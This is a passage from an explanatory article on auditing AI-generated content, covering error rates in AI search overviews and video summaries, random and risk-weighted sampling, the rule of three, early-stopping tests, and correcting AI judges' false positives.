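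The grading in this study looks fairly good. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98, and in the other two the model had overrated the support for the claim. A bigger weakness is that the software didn't read pages on social and video sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, which many overviews cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the software saved the page. In the climate category, which consists largely of weather searches, only 48% of claims had support. The 11.0% is therefore probably too high for the searches studied. Those searches also aren't typical of all searches, since just over half were about sports.

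Even so, 11.0% is far below the 33% of claims that Oumi found unsupported. Much of the difference is probably due to how each defined support, since Xu and colleagues accepted it from anywhere in any cited page, while Oumi looked only at the passages that Google's links pointed to.

The share of claims with support also depends on the questions. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, the highest share of any category, but their health sample was 74 overviews for trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health questions with grading criteria written by physicians. Many of the questions are long and complicated. After correcting for HallOumi's strictness, they estimated that only 56.7% of the cited statements had support (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). In one case, a parent asked whether to call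 a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that instruction.

### What readers take away

Readers could catch many of these errors by opening the sources, but few do. The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing of 900 American adults. When an AI summary appeared, Chandler reports, they clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits and a link inside the summary in 1%. When no summary appeared, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. Google may show summaries mostly on searches that need fewer clicks, so this comparison doesn't prove that the summaries reduce clicking. But Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which AI summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

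Google warns readers under each overview that AI can make mistakes and tells them to double-check. Such warnings may do little for people like the shoppers in the *First Impressions* experiment, who were already skeptical of AI summaries but didn't notice how much the summaries influenced them.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) studied what happens when a summary of a video is wrong. They first examined 20 video summaries and found both errors and omissions. That sample shows what kinds of mistakes occur but is too small to estimate a rate precisely. In *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025), people rated AI summaries of 120 clips and found that 45% contained something false and 36% left out a legally relevant event. Summarizing a video for legal purposes is harder than describing a dance video, and models have improved since, so these rates may not apply to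 an app like TikTok.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno then ran an experiment with 328 adults, using a single staged clip. Among those who received an accurate summary, 83.6% correctly recalled a key detail, compared with 44.8% of those who received a misleading one.

The difference of 38.8 percentage points is far too large to be explained by who happened to take part. Even with only 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 27 to 51 points. Because the researchers staged the clip, they also know what happened in it and which answers are right. The result is good evidence that one misleading summary can change what many people remember of a video.

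The experiment is much weaker evidence about summaries in general. It had hundreds of participants but only one clip, and recruiting more people would not show how the effect varies from clip to clip. If the key detail was easy to miss, the summary had an unusually large influence, and viewers might be harder to mislead about something obvious. Participants may also have read the summary more carefully than someone scrolling through an app would. And an accurate summary probably helps people remember, so the harm done by the misleading one may account for only part of the gap.

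Another experiment found a much smaller effect. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* reports that people who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than those who got honest information or none, but the difference could have been due to chance. People who discussed the material with a misleading chatbot had the most false memories. Both results could be right, since the harm from a bad summary surely depends on which detail it gets wrong and how well the reader remembers the original.

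The experiment also doesn't reveal how many people a real feature misleads, because the researchers decided who would get the misleading summary. Suppose that a million people watch videos with summaries, that 1% of them see a summary with the key detail wrong, and that the gap in the experiment applies to them:

1,000,000 viewers × 1% = 10,000 who see a misleading summary

10,000 × 38.8% ≈ 3,900 more people who get the detail wrong

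For most videos, those 3,900 people would be wrong about something trivial, but if the video shows an arrest or an accident, they may be wrong about who was at fault.

### Frequent small errors and rare severe ones

In an average accuracy figure, a wrong museum date counts as much as dangerous medical advice, so a high average can hide serious errors. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade health overviews against physicians' criteria. Of 861 overviews, 93.4% passed a general check for factual errors. For 2,065 questions, physicians had also named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim that an answer should avoid, such as recommending blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The overview made such a claim in 22.2% of those cases. Among overviews that had passed the general check, 28% made such a claim.

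The physicians' criteria take severity into account. For example, recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one loses an overview 8 points. But other criteria earn as many as 10 points, so the overview can make up the loss with good advice elsewhere, which would not undo the harm to a patient who took the double dose. A separate count of the worst outcomes is more informative. Of 413 questions that called for an emergency referral, 94.9% received an overview that sent the person to care with appropriate urgency, and about 21 did not.

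Errors also cluster in certain overviews. If the unsupported claims that Xu and colleagues found were scattered at random, an overview of average length would have about a 22% chance of containing none. But 42% contained none, while 205 overviews, or 2.7%, had support for fewer than half their claims. Some of those 205 are probably weather reports that the software checked too late. The rest most need human review, but someone who saw only the average of one unsupported claim in nine wouldn't know they existed.

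Two features can have the same accuracy even if one makes much more dangerous errors. Imagine that each publishes a million answers a day and gets 9% of them wrong. All 90,000 of the first feature's errors are wrong dates and misspelled names. The second makes 89,900 errors like these, but its other 100 are answers that recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, each to a different person. A random sample of 1,609 answers, as many as Oumi assessed in February, would contain 0.16 of the dangerous ones on average, so it would most likely contain none, and both features would score about 91%.

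## Auditing by sample

Finding 100 dangerous answers among a million takes a much larger sample than measuring how often a feature gets a date wrong. Both tasks can start with a simple random sample, in which every artifact has the same chance of selection. Software gives each of the day's artifacts a random number, reviewers read the 1,000 with the lowest numbers, and the share that fail estimates the failure rate.

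For common errors, a few hundred readings are enough. Suppose that Wayfair's annotators drew their 341 summaries at random. The usual formula gives this 95% confidence interval for the error rate they found:

16.4% ± 1.96 × √(0.164 × 0.836 ÷ 341) ≈ 16.4% ± 3.9 points

The true rate would then probably lie between about 12% and 20%. Reading 341 summaries gives almost the same precision whether the shop has 10,000 or 10 million, so a small team can measure common errors even on a very large feature. Rare failures are much harder to measure because the sample may not contain any.

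### The chance of seeing a failure

Let p be the failure rate and n the number of artifacts that reviewers read. An artifact picked at random is acceptable with probability 1 − p, so all n are acceptable with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Take a tail failure that affects 1 artifact in 100,000. A feature that publishes 10 million artifacts a day puts out about 100 of these failures daily, but someone who reads 1,000 of the day's artifacts has only about a 1% chance of seeing one:

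1 − 0.99999^1,000 ≈ 1%

For a 95% chance, n has to be large enough that 0.99999^n falls to 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99999 ≈ 300,000

Reading 300,000 artifacts at 20 seconds each would take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure at other rates.

| Failure rate | 1,000 read | 10,000 read | 300,000 read | Readings needed for a 95% chance |
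|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 95% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 26% | 3,000,000 |

Reading a small sample every day is likely to catch a rare failure eventually. Reviewers who read 1,000 artifacts a day read 365,000 in a year, which gives them a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure if failures occur at a rate of 1 in 100,000. But they need 69 days to reach a 50% chance, and by then the feature has published about 6,900 of these failures.

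These figures assume that reviewers recognize every failure they read. If they notice only half, they have to read twice as many artifacts for the same chance of catching one. The figures also assume a random sample, so they don't apply to 1,000 examples that a developer happened to have at hand.

### When a sample contains no failures

A small sample will usually contain no rare failures at all. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained to surgeons what such a result is worth. Keyhole surgery was booming, and some surgeons were claiming complication rates of zero. The explanation relies on the rule of three, which the statistician Hanley had set out in 1983. It finds the risk at which a run of n patients without a complication would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

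(1 − risk)^n = 0.05

risk = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The approximation is good when n is above 30, and even at n = 20 it gives 15% where the exact answer is 14%.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations. None of the reports mentioned a patient dying or losing a limb because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel, but the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. A limit of 12 in 100 corresponds to a series of only about 25 patients.

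Now suppose that reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen artifacts and find no failures:

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

10,000,000 artifacts × 0.1% = 10,000 failures a day

The true number may be far lower, even zero, but this sample can't rule out 10,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to 10 a day, reviewers would have to read 3 million artifacts without finding a failure. If they find one failure in 3,000, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ 3,000, or 0.16%.

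The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials, but the limits are much looser. If 2% of a news site's articles concern deaths or violent crimes, a random sample of 3,000 polls will include about 60 from such articles. If all 3,000 polls are acceptable, the failure rate in this group could still be as high as 5%, compared with 0.1% for the whole site.

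Complaints are not a probability sample, so counting them is not a substitute for auditing a sample. Drug companies face the same choice when patients or doctors report a side effect that never appeared in the trials. Regulatory guidance tells them to estimate its frequency with the rule of three and advises against using the rate of reports. The estimate can be much too high, because if a trial of 300 people produced no cases, the limit is 1%, however rare the side effect really is. A company that has received few complaints about its captions should still follow the same advice.

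### Weighting by views and risk

An auditor would learn little from reading most of that sample of 3,000 polls, because about 2,940 of them belong to articles where a poll is probably harmless, and some may have had no readers. The auditor can give more important artifacts a higher chance of selection and then correct for the unequal chances.

Pinterest, a site where people save and share images, has used this method daily for over a year to measure how much harmful content its users see. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. Its main measure is prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content:

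prevalence = Σ (views × violation) ÷ Σ views

Here "violation" is 1 if an item breaks a particular policy and 0 if it doesn't, and Σ means the sum over all items that anyone saw that day. An image with a million views counts as much as a million images with one view each, and an image that nobody saw doesn't count.

Pinterest can't label every image, so it draws a sample in which each item's chance of selection is proportional to a weight:

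weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from models Pinterest already uses to find violations. An item's chance of selection on each draw is its weight divided by the total of all weights. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect that chance. If both are 0, every item has the same chance. Pinterest sets both to 1, so an image with twice the views has twice the chance. The small positive number ε keeps the chance above zero even for an image with a score near zero. A new image without a score gets a substitute, such as the day's median.

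This sample contains far too many violations to be representative. To correct for that, the system divides each sampled item's views by its chance of selection:

estimated prevalence = Σ (views × violation ÷ chance) ÷ Σ (views ÷ chance)

The sums now cover only the sampled items. For example, an image with 100 views and a 0.4 chance of being picked on each draw counts as 100 ÷ 0.4 = 250 views each time it is picked. Its average contribution per draw is therefore 0.4 × 250 = 100, its true number of views. The chance cancels out in the same way for every item, so both sums are unbiased, whatever the risk scores are. Dividing one sum by the other introduces a slight bias, but it shrinks as the sample grows.

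The weight includes ε so that every item has some chance of selection. The correction would fail for an item with no chance, because no other item could stand in for it.

### A worked example

Suppose that a site has only three images, and that ε is small enough to ignore.

| Image | Views | Violates policy | Risk score | Weight | Chance per draw | Views ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | no | 0.1 | 60 | 0.3 | 2,000 |
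| B | 300 | no | 0.2 | 60 | 0.3 | 1,000 |
| C | 100 | yes | 0.8 | 80 | 0.4 | 250 |

Image C has 100 of the 1,000 views, so the true prevalence is 10%. Software makes 10 draws, returning each image to the pool afterwards, and gets A three times, B three times and C four times. Violations make up 40% of this sample. The correction brings the figure back down:

Violating views: 4 × 250 = 1,000

All views: (3 × 2,000) + (3 × 1,000) + (4 × 250) = 10,000

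Estimated prevalence: 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10%

The estimate is exactly right because these draws happen to match the chances. If the software had drawn C five times and A twice, the estimate would have been 15%. With C three times and A four times, it would have been 6%. Real samples have thousands of draws, so luck affects the estimate much less.

Now suppose the risk model is poor and gives C a score of 0.1. C's chance of being drawn falls to 1 in 13, and each appearance counts as 1,300 views. The two sums are still right on average, and the estimate isn't systematically too high or too low, but it varies more from sample to sample because it now depends on a rare draw that carries a lot of weight.

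Dobi and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation by making the risk scores progressively worse. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, while the confidence interval became up to 63% wider.

### What the system can detect

At Pinterest, adding the risk score to the weight gave reviewers far more violations to count. Using samples of the same size in three policy areas, Dobi and colleagues found that the share of violations was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high as with weighting by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't tell how rare these violations are.

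The risk score increases the share of violations in a sample more than it improves precision. In a simulation with 300,000 items, it nearly quadrupled the share of violations in a sample of 10,000, from 0.5% to 1.9%, and narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Without the risk score, Pinterest would need about 3.4 times as many labels for an equally narrow interval.

Giving the risk score still more influence can make the estimate less precise. When γ rose from 1 to 4 in the simulation, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the confidence interval became 2.9 times as wide. Low-scoring items had a tiny chance of selection, so any that were selected counted for a very large number of views and dominated the estimate. The 10,000 draws gave only about as much precision as 100 equally weighted ones. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that produces enough violations to count.

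With its usual settings, Pinterest can detect changes in prevalence of 5% to 6.5% from one week to another:

| Policy area | Labels a day | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% |

These are relative changes, so a 6% increase would raise violating images from, say, 0.10% of views to 0.106%. The system should catch a change of the listed size 80% of the time. That is a best case because the calculation treats each day's error as independent, while a change in what people post can distort the estimates for several days in a row.

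A judge model labels the images, and its errors may need a correction of their own.

When prevalence changes by more than the detectable amount, the system pages an on-call owner. The judge then labels the same images again, and policy experts review the violations that most affected the estimate before anyone treats the change as real. These checks are sensible because one popular image with the wrong label can move the estimate. The system also stores a breakdown of each sampled image's views, for example by country, so staff can find where an increase came from without drawing a new sample.

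Confirmed reports from users would have been a poor substitute for all this, because they correlate only weakly with prevalence.

### Applying the design to generated artifacts

Dobi and colleagues measure content that users post, so applying their design to captions or polls that a company generates extends it beyond its original use. The same formulas apply, and a company usually knows how often each caption or poll appeared on a screen.

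The risk score is harder to obtain. Pinterest already had models that recognize violations, but a filter for offensive language won't recognize a false summary. A crude score can still help a great deal. Suppose that the news site gives polls on deaths and violent crimes ten times the weight of other polls, and that all polls have similar numbers of views. The 2% of polls in this group then make up about 17% of the sample:

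(2% × 10) ÷ (2% × 10 + 98%) ≈ 17%

A sample of 3,000 now includes about 510 of these polls instead of 60. If none of them fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate for this group, instead of 5%. The limit for all the other polls rises slightly, from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Weighting by views may also be wrong for some artifacts. A false headline on someone's own post might seriously harm that person with only 40 views, yet it would hardly affect prevalence. A company could draw a second sample, not weighted by views, from artifacts that name private individuals.

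Sampling will still not detect small changes in the rate of tail failures. By Dobi and colleagues' approximations, detecting a 6% change takes about 620 failures in each day's sample. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a simple random sample would have to contain 62 million artifacts, about six times as many as the feature publishes. A sample of 100,000 would contain one such failure on average, or perhaps 10 if risk scores helped as much as they do at Pinterest. That is enough to find examples and to notice if the rate triples, but not to detect a 6% increase.

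Some companies may have no outputs to sample because the model runs on the user's phone, as Apple's seems to. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes an audit of a widely used model of this type, whose failures reach users without server moderation. The audit used public test questions, not a random sample of what people saw on their phones. The maker could ask users to share their summaries, but summaries from volunteers would not be a random sample either.

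### Stopping early

A sample size fixed in advance is often wasteful. If nine of the first ten captions are wrong, an auditor doesn't need to read another 990 to know the feature has a problem. But an auditor who stops as soon as the results look convincing can't rely on ordinary statistical tests. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has that chance only if the auditor looks at the data once, and each further look raises it.

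Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, show how much repeated checks can raise the rate of false alarms. They simulated 1,000 surveys in which the factor under study had no effect, and checked the results after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. An ordinary 5% test raised a false alarm at some point in about 35% of the surveys, compared with under 5% for a test designed for repeated checks.

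Staff can make the same mistake with a dashboard of failure rates, because they can look at it whenever they like and act when a figure seems alarming. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) made this argument about the dashboards companies use for website experiments.

Tests that allow repeated looks often work like a series of bets. Suppose that a company claims that at most 10% of its captions fail, and an auditor suspects that the rate is really 30%. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and reads randomly chosen captions one at a time. Each failure multiplies the stake by 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3. Each acceptable caption multiplies it by 0.7 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.78. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the bet is fair:

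(10% × 3) + (90% × 0.78) ≈ 1

If the true rate is exactly 10%, the stake on average neither grows nor shrinks, and if the rate is lower, the stake tends to shrink. Ville's inequality shows that in both cases the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the auditor continues. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every caption, stop when it reaches 20, and reject the company's claim with at most a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim.

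Suppose that the first seven captions include four failures:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78 ≈ 38

That is enough, and three failures in a row would have been too, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If the auditor is right that 30% of captions fail, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 20 captions.

The same idea can produce a confidence interval that stays valid however often the auditor looks at it. Statisticians call the series of intervals a confidence sequence. *RiLACS* (2021) applies confidence sequences to election audits, in which officials check randomly chosen ballots and may stop as soon as the whole interval supports the result.

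Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, combine early stopping with weighting to estimate what fraction of a company's reported money is misstated. Their method selects transactions in proportion to their value, which serves the same purpose as views at Pinterest. It can also use an AI system's risk scores to narrow the interval, and it stops using them if they prove useless.

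They also say that an auditor who wants to be completely certain should check the largest transactions first and stop when the rest add up to a tolerable amount. This could work well for some generated features. If a few hundred headlines receive most of a day's views, an editor can read those and then sample from the rest.

Early stopping requires wider intervals, because they have to be valid whenever the auditor stops. When Molitor and colleagues reanalyzed a large survey about asylum seekers, ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, while the wider ones excluded it for 20. Early stopping saves the most work when a feature's failure rate is far from the limit, but if the rate is close to the limit, the auditor may end up reading more than a fixed sample would have required.

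*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the human labeling an audit needs by using AI judgments to direct people toward the items whose labels are hardest to predict. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best earlier method. A simple random sample of 385 gives an ordinary 95% interval of that width, provided the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and looks at the results only once.

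### Choosing what to read next

Someone who finds a bad summary of a court case will usually check the summaries of other court cases next. Engineers who test AI products often work this way, with only 10 to 50 examples. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to draw valid conclusions from such a search.

The method tests whether the system has a failure mode, meaning a sizable group of cases in which accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. In the experiments, a group had to make up at least 5% of all cases to count. The method can't estimate the average failure rate, because the auditor deliberately looks for failures. The method of Gao and colleagues can, because it keeps every item's chance of selection above zero and corrects for differences in those chances, as Pinterest does.

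The auditor bets against the system as in the captions example, but can choose a new group of cases before each bet. If no failure mode exists, no way of choosing groups gives the auditor an advantage. A stake that reaches 20 is therefore good evidence of a failure mode, even if the auditor followed hunches and had no plan for when to stop.

Passing the audit requires a separate test. After a set number of readings, a second stake begins to grow whenever the groups the auditor picks do better than the threshold. If this stake reaches 20 before the first stake does, the system passes, but the result holds only for this auditor. In a simulation where the system did badly on chemistry questions, auditors with a rigid plan often missed the weakness and passed the system. A search could show that no failure mode exists only if the auditor were certain to find any that did.

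Zhou and colleagues then tried the method on a real language model pipeline that reads hospital notes and extracts facts about patients' lives, such as whether they have housing or use drugs. Experts had already annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 answers to compare. The pipeline agreed with the experts on 88% of them. Agreement was 100% for the date of a patient's last drug use but only 68% for the patient's contacts and 58% for whether the patient was a high priority.

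The researchers set the threshold at 83%. The pipeline would pass on its average, even though 11 of the 28 categories were below the threshold. The automated auditor did not know how accurate each category was. It started with 20 random answers and updated its predictions of where the pipeline would go wrong after each further label. Over 40 repeated runs, it learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The best version of the test detected the failure mode more often and with fewer labels than the others, except when the auditor knew in advance which categories were weak. Zhou and colleagues report that, across all their experiments, 20 observations were sometimes enough.

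This is encouraging for small features, because an auditor with a modest budget could discover that a summarizer does badly on court cases even if its average is good. But the experiment used existing annotations from one medical center, and the weaknesses were large, with agreement of 58% being easy to distinguish from 83%. The 5% minimum is also too high for many of the failures that embarrass companies. If articles about deaths and violent crimes make up 2% of a site, an auditor would have to lower the minimum before the test could treat them as a group. The test doesn't apply to a single grotesque caption in 100,000, because one caption isn't a group.

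### Failures that a sample cannot stop or count

An audit of a sample of published artifacts misses nearly all failures and finds the rest only after the public could have seen them. Auditing before publication would let reviewers block the bad artifacts they read, but the bad artifacts they didn't read would still be published.

Sampling can prevent failures indirectly when they follow a pattern. If Microsoft had read even 50 trial polls on articles about deaths, it would probably have found several in bad taste and stopped attaching polls to such articles. But someone would first have had to decide to check those polls and to count a tasteless one as a failure.

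At Pinterest, the judge model applies a written policy, so an image that is harmful in a way the policy doesn't cover gets a 0, like any harmless image. Experts study popular violations that keep turning up and sometimes clarify the policy, but they start from images the judge has flagged. People also check a random part of each day's sample, using the same policy.

The poll about Lilie James's death could have passed an audit in the same way. A reviewer whose form covered only slurs, false statements and mismatches with the article would have marked it acceptable, which would have slightly lowered the measured failure rate.

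## Estimating failure rates with AI judges and model probabilities

Pinterest can label as many as 100,000 images a day for one policy because a judge model does nearly all the labeling. The judge receives an image or a few frames of a video, its title and other text, and a prompt that explains the policy. It returns a label, a short reason and a confidence score. Dobi and colleagues report that this costs about 95% less than human review. A judge for captions or summaries could work the same way, but it would also need the source material.

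Judges like this can be nearly as accurate as a person. Pinterest's policy experts decided the correct labels for a set of test items, and Dobi and colleagues used them to compare several models with a single trained reviewer. On one policy, the share of violations caught by a majority vote of three models was 5.0 percentage points lower than the reviewer's, but the share of acceptable items wrongly flagged was also 2.7 points lower. On another policy, both differences were under one point.

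That is good enough for measuring common failures, but when failures are rare, a judge's few mistakes can easily outnumber the real failures.

### How false positives distort a rare rate

Let θ be the true failure rate, r the judge's recall and f its false positive rate. The judge flags a share r of the failures and a share f of everything else:

measured rate = r·θ + f·(1 − θ)

Take a feature with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable artifacts. In a million artifacts:

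1,000 failures × 90% = 900 rightly flagged

999,000 acceptable artifacts × 0.1% = 999 wrongly flagged

measured rate = 1,899 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.19%

The measured rate is nearly double the true one, and more than half of the flags are wrong, even though the judge labels about 99.9% of the artifacts correctly. The table shows the results the same judge would give at other true failure rates.

| True failure rate | Measured rate | Error |
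|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 9% too low |
| 1% | 1.0% | almost none |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 90% too high |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 11 times the truth |
| 0.001% | 0.10% | 101 times the truth |

When failures are rare, missed failures distort the measured rate much less than false positives do. A judge that misses half of all failures can at most halve the measured rate, but false positives can multiply it a hundredfold. Pinterest therefore adjusts its prompts to reduce false positives, as long as recall stays acceptable.

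False positives also make trends hard to read. If the true rate in the example doubles to 0.2%, the measured rate rises from 0.19% to 0.28%, an increase of only 47%. If the true rate stays the same but f doubles, perhaps because the judge's provider has updated the model, the measured rate rises to 0.29%, and someone looking at a dashboard could not tell which change had happened.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

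Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same trouble with rare diseases:

θ = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

(0.1899% − 0.1%) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.1%

This recovers the true rate exactly only because the example supplies the exact value of f. In practice, people have to estimate f by reading acceptable artifacts and counting how many the judge flagged. If they read 1,000, they should expect one false positive, but they could easily find none or two. Finding none would give a corrected failure rate of 0.21%, and finding two would give −0.01%, which is impossible.

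Reading ten times as many artifacts helps less than one might hope. Suppose people read 10,000 acceptable artifacts and find 10 false positives. The 95% confidence interval for f then runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from 0.007% to 0.16%. Having the judge label another billion artifacts wouldn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the human check. Uncertainty about recall matters much less. Raising r from 0.80 to 0.95 would only lower the corrected rate from 0.11% to 0.09%.

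Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the correction when f exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's labels differ from people's labels by nearly as much as the smallest change the system should detect. In the example, f is more than half of the measured rate, so the correction would apply. Pinterest estimates r and f from a random part of its daily sample because a judge may make more mistakes on popular or risky images than on a convenient test set.

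### Letting people correct the judge

Researchers often check that a judge agrees with people on some convenient set of examples, then discard the human labels and rely on the judge alone. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes keeping the human labels and using them in the estimate. The judge labels everything, people label a random part, and their disagreements on that part correct the judge's overall rate:

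estimated rate = judge's overall rate + (people's rate − judge's rate on the part that people read)

Suppose that a judge labels 100,000 product summaries and fails 20% of them. People read a random 400 and fail 64, or 16%. The judge failed 84 of the same 400, or 21%, so on this part its rate was 5 points too high:

20% + (16% − 21%) = 15%

The human labels alone would have given 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.6 points. If the judge and the people disagreed on 36 of the 400 summaries, the combined estimate has an interval of about ±2.9 points. Getting an interval that narrow without a judge would take about 610 human labels.

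The estimate is right on average even if the judge is terrible, because people rate a random sample of the outputs, which gives an unbiased measure of the judge's error. How much human work the judge saves depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. R² is 0 for a useless judge, which saves no work, and 1 for a perfect one.

Kim's formulas show how many human ratings a given judge can replace. Suppose that an evaluator would need 200 human ratings without a judge. If R² is 0.70 and the judge rates 2,000 items, 65 human ratings give the same precision. If the judge rates only 400 items, 100 are enough. But no amount of judging can bring the number below a floor:

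200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60 human ratings

An AI judge saves little human work if its ratings predict human ratings poorly. Suppose the goal is to match the precision of 100 human ratings. If the judge's R² with human ratings is 0.1, this takes 95 human ratings when the judge provides 200 ratings, and 92 when it provides 400. If R² is 0.8, it takes 33 human ratings with 200 from the judge, and 25 with 400.

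A judge may also be much better on some artifacts than on others. Kim cites research on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, depending on which quality they were rating. People should then read more of the artifacts on which the judge is weak. In Kim's examples, this reduces human work by up to 12.9% compared with dividing the reading evenly, but by only about 2% when the judge's performance is more uniform. The evaluator has to estimate R² from a pilot, and if the estimate is too high, the final result will be less precise than planned.

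### When direct auditing is cheaper

Using a judge can also increase the number of human labels an audit needs. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then judge each other's answers, which gave 56 pairs of a judge and a model under test. For each pair, they calculated how many human labels the Rogan–Gladen correction would need to estimate the model's accuracy, and compared this with having people check random answers directly. The judge saved human labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs on text questions and in none on questions with images. The calculation also favors the judges, because it leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers to test them on.

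A judge's agreement with human labels was a poor predictor of how many labels it would save. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have taken about four times as many human labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored almost as well. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which would have saved about 31% of the human labels.

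Running the judge also costs money. In that best pair, the judge saves money if a human label costs more than about 9 cents. For the other five, the break-even price ranges from 34 cents to $21.55. At $15 an hour, a 20-second look at a poll costs about 8 cents, so none of the six judges would save money. A ten-minute check of a summary against its source costs $2.50, and four of the six would save money there.

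These judges had to be able to answer difficult exam questions. Comparing a summary with its source is easier, so a judge would probably do better at it. But when failures are rare, even an excellent judge may not reduce the number of human labels needed. By the formula Choi and colleagues use, the judge in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, would require about 26% more human labels than a direct audit.

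That is an argument against the Rogan–Gladen correction more than against the judge. The correction uses human labels only to measure the judge's errors, whereas Kim's design also uses them as direct evidence of how often the feature fails. For the same judge, R² is about 0.43, so Kim's design could need as few as 57% of the labels that a direct audit needs. The design would have to count each flag as 0.47 of a failure, because only 47% of the flags are right.

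People can save more by reading flagged artifacts at a much higher rate than the rest, as Pinterest does when it weights its sample by risk. Suppose that they read 1,000 flagged artifacts and 10,000 unflagged ones, and find 474 failures in the first group and one in the second:

(0.19% × 47.4%) + (99.81% × 0.01%) ≈ 0.10%

The 95% interval is roughly 0.09% to 0.15%. Reading 11,000 randomly chosen artifacts would find about 11 failures and give an interval of 0.05% to 0.18%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the failures the judge missed, because one failure among 10,000 unflagged artifacts is too few to estimate their failure rate precisely.

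### Errors that judges and people share

Using several judges seems an obvious way to reduce false positives. If three judges each wrongly flag 1% of acceptable artifacts, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote wrongly flags very few:

(3 × 1% × 1% × 99%) + (1% × 1% × 1%) ≈ 0.03%

If three judges each have a 1% false positive rate and all wrongly flag the same artifacts, their majority vote also has a 1% false positive rate. If they share only half of their false positives, the majority's rate is at least 0.5%, about 17 times the rate for independent judges.

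Gao and colleagues note that different language models often make highly correlated errors. Pinterest's results are consistent with this. On one of its policies, the majority vote of three models had the same false positive rate as the two models with the lowest rates, but it should have been lower if the models' errors were independent. The vote still caught more violations than either of those two models.

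A company therefore can't treat agreement among judges as evidence that they are right. Three models might all accept the poll about Lilie James, for example, because it matched its article. Human labels on a random sample correct for shared errors without assuming anything about how the judges' mistakes are related. Gao and colleagues describe a method that uses three judges and relies on human labels in this way.

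Human labels also contain errors. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three people was more accurate than a single reviewer. If people wrongly fail one acceptable artifact in 1,000, they distort a failure rate of 0.1% as badly as the judge in the example does, and comparing the judge's labels with theirs won't reveal the error. When failures are rare, a second person should check every artifact that the first one fails, which adds little work.

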